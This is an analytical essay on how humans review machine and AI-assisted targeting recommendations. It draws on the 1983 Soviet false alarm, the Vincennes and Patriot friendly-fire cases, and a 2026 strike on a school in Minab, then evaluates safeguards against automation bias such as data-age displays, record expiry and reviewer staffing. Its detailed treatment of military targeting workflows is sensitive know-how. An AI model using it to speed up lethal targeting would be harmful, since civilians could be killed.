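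Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, which may be part of the remedy. If that disclosure stayed with a target through to the strike record, investigators would at least know which strikes to compare.

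## What inquiries into mistaken strikes and near misses found

Armies rarely reconstruct an ordinary strike, but after a disaster investigators may spend months interviewing people and studying recorded data second by second. They can then compare what a machine displayed with what people believed. The two diverged in different ways in a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, the loss of an airliner in 1988, the loss of two friendly jets in 2003, and the strike on the school in Minab in 2026.

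### A false launch warning, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov controlled no weapons, but he had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and they would advise the country's leaders.

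An American missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had only minutes to report if the leaders were to have time to decide. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he thought the satellite system had entered service too early, and that colleagues checking other data had seen no missiles. He told the BBC 30 years later that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

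Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Their inquiry stayed secret, so most of the detail comes from Petrov's own interviews and from a retired general.

Petrov was right to doubt the alarm, because even a reliable system's warnings of a rare event can be mostly false. Suppose that on a given night the chance of an American attack is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. Even if the satellites never miss a real attack, only about 1 per cent of alarms would then signal one. An officer who thought war much more likely, as many people did that autumn, might put the chance of attack at one in 1,000, and an alarm would then be about as likely to be real as false. The reliability rating on Petrov's screen described the signal and did not account for how rarely countries start nuclear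 wars.

Petrov's reasoning could also have been wrong, because a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have begun with five missiles. It is uncertain how close the world came to war, since his superiors might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack whatever he told them.

### What Aegis got right aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports the common account that the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, correctly identified an airliner and the crew ignored it.

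The ship's recorded data showed that Aegis had measured the flight correctly. The plane was climbing steadily along a commercial air route, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But Aegis could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter. It supplied the plane's position, height, speed and code, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

The crew of the USS Vincennes misidentified Iran Air Flight 655 early in the encounter. An operator selected the airliner on a screen, but the equipment that read transponder codes was still set to receive signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. It picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the approaching aircraft. The crew also checked the airline timetable but did not find Flight 655, which had taken off 27 minutes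 late.

Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, some of them reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack they expected. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the Navy had lost 37 sailors the year before when an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw much the same track and judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

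The equipment made the crew's mistake easier. A small screen displayed altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings during a battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended better displays. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma's 2001 analysis of data quality discusses how the ships' data link had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American jet that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received the jet's data instead of the airliner's.

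Fogarty's team thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. That is a good reason to make a machine's measurements easier to see, but not to trust a machine to identify targets, because Aegis did not identify the aircraft.

The Navy was also investigating one of its own ships. Fogarty recommended no punishment for Rogers, and American officials did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The recorded data make the account of the airliner's flight hard to dispute, but officials could still leave out facts about the ship.

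### One minute at a Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, accepted this classification and fired in self-defence.

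In 2004, a British board of inquiry reported several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily ask anyone else about the track.

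The board also examined how the Army had trained the crew before the war. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general but included little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them while they waited, and they had no evidence to justify that risk.

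Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. In his account, when the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

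The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This would help only if operators had information to check the computer against. Petrov doubted his computer because he knew its weaknesses and how an enemy would probably attack. A Patriot crew with up-to-date information on Iraq's missiles and friendly jets' routes home might have had similar grounds for doubt, even with only a minute to decide.

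### How a school stayed on the target list

At about 11.20 in the morning on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, where girls and boys studied on separate floors. The United States had had about ten years to correct its record of the building, which was a fixed site. Airwars (2026) named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count was 156. Higher totals came mainly from early statements by Iranian officials and state media.

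Parents had half an hour's notice or less that the school was closing because of the war, and many had not yet arrived. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first missile hit, and the second missile hit that area too.

The target was a Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 show the school inside the same compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis of later images, reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main target database, still listed the building as part of the base. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that Central Command,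 which runs American operations in the region, used that information to create the strike coordinates.

In 2019 one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting its entry, and a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the Pentagon complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

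The value of repeated reviews depends on whether each reviewer looks at new evidence. Suppose one review misses 20 per cent of outdated entries. Four reviews would together miss only about 0.16 per cent if each used fresh evidence, but still close to 20 per cent if every reviewer reread the same entry beside the same old photograph.

In July, three sources told CNN that, as the war approached, senior commanders had received database warnings to re-verify old intelligence on Iranian targets and had gone ahead without doing so. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the platform staff used to develop targets.

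*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest account of the pressure behind that choice. Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts could not update every entry, so they began with the mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, unchanged.

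Checking the launchers first was sensible, since a launcher that moved last week is more likely than a building to be in the wrong place on the map. But commanders struck the unchecked buildings when they could have left them for later. Repetition may also have made the warnings less effective. If most entries on a list carry the same notice to update before use, an analyst can't tell from the notice which of them is a school.

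The Pentagon had also cut many of the staff who looked for civilians near targets. The Intercept (2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had left fewer than 20 such staff in the whole department, and that none of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They might have missed the school as others had, but they would have been looking for civilians, while the analysts were checking a naval base.

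The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, with more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. There was probably still time for a basic check. Spending ten minutes on a recent satellite image for each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or a little over three hours for 50 analysts. Correcting an entry through official channels would take longer, but an analyst could take a doubtful building off the first day's list without doing that. Commanders may have had good reason to hit the naval base early, before its boats left, but the school was a separate building, and they could have postponed striking it with little disadvantage.

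### People, data or Maven

Published accounts disagree about how much AI contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that AI mainly helped with moving or unidentified targets, whereas the base was a fixed target that Central Command had probably listed long before.

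Bloomberg's September investigation drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to Erfan, the inquiry found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag on Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

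| Account | Where the main failure lay | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor's sources (Albergotti) | People missed changes in imagery and public information about the school | Not to blame; AI might have caught the mistake |
| Los Angeles Times (The Decoder) | The 2019 note never reached an ageing database | Some experts think automated checks could help in future |
| CNN's sources (The New Arab) | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | No fault reported |
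| Bloomberg's sources (Erfan) | Old intelligence and imagery, and staff cuts | Staff relied too much on Maven |
| Palantir (Erfan) | The underlying data, for which it denies responsibility | No evidence of fault |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources mostly explained how a school came to be labeled as military, and Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught the label in time. People could have made the original mistake and then relied on software to find it. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates the findings beneath it, which list AI as one cause among several.

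The accounts also rest on different evidence. Albergotti's sources largely described normal procedure, such as that reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They did not establish that anyone looked closely at this one. Bloomberg's sources are better evidence of what happened because they had access to an inquiry that had interviewed those involved, but they are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their account against the inquiry's text. Everyone involved also has an interest in how the strike is explained, since officers may prefer to blame software or another agency's database, and Palantir has a product to protect.

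A more important factual disagreement is over where the target came from. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's sources thought the target came from a list that people had compiled over decades. Both could be right, because Maven could have recommended a target from an old list. In that case, the false label would have come from the database, and Maven would have sped up the process and placed the site high in the queue. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor about the war as a whole said that AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Maven's recommendation would fit that description too, since a program can work as designed and still pass on a wrong label.

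Several failures combined to allow the strike, and correcting any one of them might have prevented it. Asking whether people or AI caused the strike obscures this. An updated entry would probably have kept the school off the list. A link between the 2019 note and the database might also have done so, as might a commander who heeded the warnings or an internet search, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

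### An alert that never came

If Bloomberg's sources are right about what staff expected, the reliance on Maven looks like an omission error, as when students in Skitka's study overlooked events that their aid had missed. An officer who assumes that software will flag an old record takes the absence of a warning to mean that the record is sound and doesn't check it, so a mistake can happen without anyone following bad advice.

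The absence of a warning is informative only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 10 per cent of target records are out of date. If a program flags nine in ten of those and never flags an up-to-date record, an unflagged record has about a 1 per cent chance of being out of date. If the program does not check for old records, the chance is still 10 per cent, but the officer sees the same screen with no warning.

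Palantir's statement suggests that the company did not intend Maven to find such faults. If so, some Central Command staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised to perform. Palantir has since added a function to re-review the intelligence behind a target. This is consistent with an earlier gap in checking but does not prove that the gap caused the strike.

Commanders also overrode warnings from the database, which is almost the reverse of an omission error. If an officer accepted the school as a target because Maven recommended it, that was a commission error. An omission error, an override and a commission error could all have happened in one strike, because different people handled the target at different stages. Training officers to be more sceptical of recommendations would have addressed only the commission error.

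It is also unclear whether anyone skipped a check because of Maven. Staff may have said afterwards that they expected a warning because this was easier than admitting they had not looked. Maven's logs could help by showing who opened the record and whether they called up a recent image.

### The unpublished inquiry

According to one of CNN's sources, American officials understood within days that old information had probably caused the strike, although President Trump at first blamed Iran. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which the DIA normally examines all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance.

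A general from outside Central Command ran a separate investigation and submitted a report in April. A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but it does not explain why Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers when other commanders were still using the same databases to strike Iran and could have benefited from the lessons.

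In June, senators proposed withholding much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon submitted its unredacted investigations into civilian harm, including the one on Minab (Associated Press, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished Minab report until at least after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

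The main official findings made public therefore come from outside the United States. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. It described the school as clearly identifiable and judged that leaving the old entry uncorrected was worse than simple carelessness. The State Department rejected the report as not credible. The mission could establish what the school looked like from above and for how long, but only the Pentagon can show what was on its officers' screens.

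### What a few disasters cannot show about rates

Investigations like these can establish that a kind of failure happens and how it happens, but not how often, because they begin with a disaster. Petrov became famous for disbelieving a false alarm. His story alone would make distrusting warnings look safer than it is, because no nuclear attack on the Soviet Union ever came, so there is no matching case of an officer who disbelieved a real warning.

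The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. In the 2003 invasion, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, killed friendly aircrew. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with so many batteries and flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. The rate per engagement is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot's recommendation to fire, while the rate per flight is more useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery.

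The number of mistaken strikes in Iran is unknown. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That figure leaves out any mistakes not under active investigation, and an official told The Intercept that Central Command's one remaining specialist would face hundreds of Iranian cases. The 13,000 targets struck by early April could include one mistake like Minab, a rate of under 0.01 per cent, or 130, a rate of 1 per cent, and nothing published so far rules out either figure.

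Judging Maven's effect would also require a comparison with wars fought before it. In 1999, long before targeting staff had AI to rely on, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency had put it at the wrong address, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its former site. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the attack, but it went ahead. Two such strikes, 27 years apart, are not enough to show whether AI has made this kind of mistake more or less likely.

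## Measures meant to keep human review effective

Analysts reviewed the record of the Minab school several times without correcting it, so ordering one more review would not by itself prevent another such strike. Reviewers also need evidence that could expose a mistake, time to examine it, and the authority to reject the target. The proposed safeguards change what reviewers see, prepare people and decisions in advance, add software to check other software, or add staff.

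### Rival explanations, dates and error rates

Talbert mainly proposes to counter the triage trap, in which alternative explanations never reach the commander, by requiring software to display them. For the school at the edge of the contested town, the screen would list "barracks", "shelter for displaced families" and "aid depot", with the evidence for and against each. An officer could then see that crates and parked vehicles fit all three explanations, while washing lines full of children's clothes fit only the shelter well.

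There is little evidence that people use such lists well, and a top-three display still misled people in the experiment by Rovira and colleagues. Intelligence agencies have long taught a pencil-and-paper version, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts who used it skipped some steps. The method did not clearly stop them from favouring evidence that fitted their existing beliefs, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. Software could do the scoring, but an officer in a hurry could still read only the top entry. The list is more useful if it also includes a quick test, such as one drone pass at breakfast time to see who comes out.

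Showing the age of the data might not prevent another failure like the one at Minab, because commanders bypassed the alerts they already had. Doctors do something similar with warnings about drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them, often because the warning did not matter for that patient. A specific warning gives an officer more reason to stop. "Record out of date" could apply to half the list, but an officer who reads "last checked against a 2013 image; the newest image shows a new wall and a separate gate" knows what to look at.

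An error rate measured in tests helps only if the test conditions resemble the present ones. West Point cadets paid more attention to an adviser described as well tested, although they could not check the description. A less misleading display would show that the detector was right in 41 of the last 50 cases that people checked in snow. That is 82 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be from 70 to 90 per cent. Even accurate figures may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a program but did not improve their final decisions. An officer who learns that a label is doubtful still needs another way to find out what the building is.

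### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's advice at once, with an explanation or a note about its uncertainty. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it at once, though they still followed some of it.

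The participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An army that chose a design based on its officers' preferences might therefore pick a less safe one. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

Professionals may react differently from volunteers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them stick to it. Because this entrenches wrong answers as well as protecting right ones, the method suits reviewers who are competent without the software. An inexperienced reviewer who routinely mistakes schools for barracks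 would be harder to correct after recording an answer first.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not slow the radiologists, but it added about 17 seconds under the countdown in the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues. That delay hardly matters in a 20-minute review, but it would take up almost a quarter of the time in a cell that allows 72 seconds per target. Officers there would be tempted to enter any answer just to reveal the AI's.

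Talbert proposes a milder version, in which the officer sees the recommendation but not the confidence score until after recording a judgment. This removes the influence of a figure like "94 per cent", but the officer still sees the recommendation first, and in most experiments the recommendation was what misled people. Talbert would also require a one-sentence reason for each strike and make it as easy to question a target as to approve it. If questioning takes five clicks and approval takes one, tired people will approve. The number of clicks is easy to fix, but officers could paste in a stock reason or have a language model draft one, and Talbert accepts that people will find ways round such rules under pressure.

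### When explanations mislead

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining an AI's recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. The tasks included judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The finding gives reason to doubt the common expectation that an officer who can see why a program chose a target will catch more of its mistakes.

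An explanation usually gives the evidence for one answer. Suppose the program highlights crates at the school's door and adds "consistent with ammunition resupply". The officer sees the crates and feels that they have checked the label. But the officer has confirmed only that there are crates, and has not asked whether an aid agency would deliver food in the same way. A fluent explanation also makes a program seem competent, and reading it takes time the officer could have spent on the images.

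Explanations can help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In hard mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. The military equivalent is a pair of dated photographs of the same building, shown side by side. An officer can compare them in half a minute and might notice signs of civilian use, such as a playground.

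Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, among other measures, that armies preserve the written reasoning of language models so that people can audit it. An investigator could learn a lot from those records in a month, but a reviewer with only a minute would just have another page of plausible text to read. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect what determined its answer.

### Training on a program's mistakes

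CSET recommends thorough training for everyone who operates decision support systems, and formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. It also recommends that units recertify regularly and appoint a "responsible AI officer" to record errors and near misses, much as safety officers record accidents. These recommendations come from analysis, not trials, but psychologists have tested some of the ideas behind them.

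Teaching people about automation bias has a limited effect. Students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after learning about it. Letting people experience an aid's failures seems to work better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice, though they still didn't check everything they should have.

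The effect will probably fade if the software then works well for months, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely find. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it and 30 per cent of the time when one in a hundred did. Airports respond to this problem by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Planting known errors in a targeting cell's queue would likewise keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. But each planted error takes up a reviewer's time, and someone must make sure that none reaches a pilot.

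Training also goes out of date whenever the software changes. It doesn't give reviewers more time during an engagement, so a well-trained reviewer with only 20 seconds can't make the checks they know they should make.

### Decisions made when there is time

Analysts can complete some checks long before the deadline. An analyst may spend a week establishing that a building is a hospital and then add it to the no-strike list, where any officer can look it up in seconds. Such a list suits time pressure better than almost any other safeguard, but it protects only the places listed.

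Michigan Public (2026) reports that the US military's civilian-harm teams helped compile the lists, including schools, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians lived close by. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), American forces had in recent years come to rely on several intelligence sources, advice on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased report on the Pentagon's main civilian-protection centre, whose staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025 while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may well help the remaining staff write assessments faster, but it can't call a commander to argue for delaying a strike.

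Intelligence could also carry an expiry date. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but nobody necessarily reviews it again until commanders consider a strike. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* adds that officers are then expected to check old entries against newer imagery. This check therefore takes place when everyone is busiest.

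The risk grows with a record's age. If 2 per cent of buildings changed their use each year (an invented but modest figure), about 18 per cent of ten-year-old records would be wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent of three-month-old records. Under an expiry rule, an old entry would drop off the list of approved targets until someone renewed it. This is stronger than a warning because the target is not struck if the commander does nothing. The rule would fail if analysts renewed entries in bulk, as they might when thousands expire in the week before a war. Renewal should therefore require a new image or report, and striking an expired target should require a superior's signature. Entries for mobile launchers need to expire within minutes or hours, while those for runways can last for years.

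Commanders can likewise set limits on expected civilian harm in advance, so that an officer with ten minutes to decide does not have to choose one. But a limit set too high affects every strike that follows, as reports about Israel's casualty limits in Gaza suggest. Officers may also treat a limit of five deaths as permission to cause five, although the law still requires them to avoid any they feasibly can. The limit is also checked against an estimate, so if software counts phones and misses children who don't carry them, a strike may be approved even though it would kill more civilians than the limit allows.

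CSET would also have commanders specify the time, place and context in which staff may use a tool, and prepare to adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. A commander might allow a vehicle detector to nominate targets in open country in clear weather, but in towns or snow allow it only to suggest where a drone should look. There is also a legal argument for this. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that an attacker's duty to verify targets includes taking precautions to make sure that an AI system used in targeting is accurate and reliable.

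Such conditions spare the officer from judging a program's reliability during a fight, but somebody must notice when they no longer hold. Snow is easy to see, but the first sign of a new type of decoy may be a run of wasted missiles. Regular spot checks of the detector's output would reveal the change sooner. The commander who wrote the conditions can also waive them under pressure.

### Maven after Minab

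After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

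This kind of check still works well under time pressure, because software can compare a thousand records with recent images in the time an analyst takes to open one. Making the comparison automatic may also remove a flaw in the older procedure, which depended on a reviewer becoming suspicious first. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for a computer comparison of satellite images, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to find the Minab site odd.

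An automated check can use only the data its software can read, which does not include the note an analyst made about Minab in 2019. Image comparison will not reveal that families have moved into a barracks if its walls look the same as before. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, for good reason, since an enemy could otherwise get a barracks removed by painting a playground on its yard. But until a person corrects an outdated entry, another headquarters using other software will still see the old label.

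Staff may also rely on the new check as some apparently relied on the old Maven. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of a day's nominations are wrong. The software catches 90 per cent of the 15 faults it can detect and none of the other five. Attentive reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults that reach them, while reviewers who trust the check catch 10 per cent.

| Who checks | Detectable faults that get through | Undetectable faults that get through | Total |
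|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewers, no software check | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Software check and attentive reviewers | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Software check and relaxed reviewers | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

Even relaxed reviewers with the check let fewer faults through than attentive reviewers without it, so the fear of over-reliance is not a good reason to reject the check. But they let through more than twice as many of the faults that the check cannot detect. If the check could not detect 12 of the 20 faults, instead of five, relaxed reviewers using it would let through about 11.5 faults, more than attentive reviewers let through without it.

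The balance therefore depends on which faults the software misses, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any test of this. Officers could keep more of the benefit if the screen listed what the software had not examined. Instead of "No inconsistencies found", which encourages an officer to move on, it could say "Compared with an image from 12 February; not compared with school registers or analysts' notes". The officer would then know where to start checking.

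### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

These measures work only if reviewers have time to use them. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations a day and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each, long enough to look at recent images, search public records and read the main reports. The reviews would take about 333 hours a day, which would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Two independent reviews of every nomination would require 84. Nobody reviews images well for eight hours without a break, so if each shift included six useful hours, even a single review of each nomination would require 56 people.

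Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for careful review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. If each review took 20 minutes and there were four stages, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 167 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would probably do more good by spending those hours on targets that are buildings in towns.

Even 84 trained reviewers is a small number for a military in which, as Harper reported, more than 100,000 people use Maven. The first day against Iran was also the worst case. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day. The official total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages 342 a day, enough for 15 reviewers to check each target once or 29 to check each twice. The real requirement would be somewhat higher if reviewers reject any nominations, because they would then have to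 review more targets than are struck.

Few headquarters staffed for the old pace will have that many reviewers. According to CSIS, the thousand targets in the first 24 hours were ten times what was possible before Maven. Five reviewers can spend 20 minutes or more on each of 100 targets a day, but only 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000.

Nominations also arrive unevenly, which a daily average does not show. With 42 reviewers split across three shifts, 14 are on duty at a time, and together they can complete 42 reviews an hour. If 100 nominations arrive at once, the last waits well over two hours, by which time a mobile launcher will have moved. A headquarters needs either spare reviewers or a rule for which targets to review first.

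An enemy may not allow even 20 minutes to review a launcher, or to review most targets when a country is under surprise attack. But in a campaign that an army plans itself, most of the first targets are buildings, runways and depots, which don't move. Suppose 800 of the thousand targets are fixed. Four people could review them once over the ten working days before the war. On the day itself, nine people could give 20 minutes to each of the 200 mobile targets, and another nine could spend five minutes comparing each fixed target with a new image, in case families had moved into an empty building overnight.

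Real preparations are less orderly. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack on Iran. Reviewing 500 late additions for 20 minutes each would take 167 hours, or about four days for five people. Secrecy may keep the reviewers from knowing which list is urgent. If they can't finish, the commander can limit the first day's strikes to reviewed targets and leave the rest for the second day, but this gives the enemy a day to empty some of the unreviewed ones.

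Extra reviewers cannot help when a missile is 83 seconds away. Air-defence crews have to do their checking before the raid, when engineers can still narrow the computer's criteria to the weapons the enemy actually has, as the British board wanted for the Patriot, and crews can still learn the routes friendly aircraft take home.
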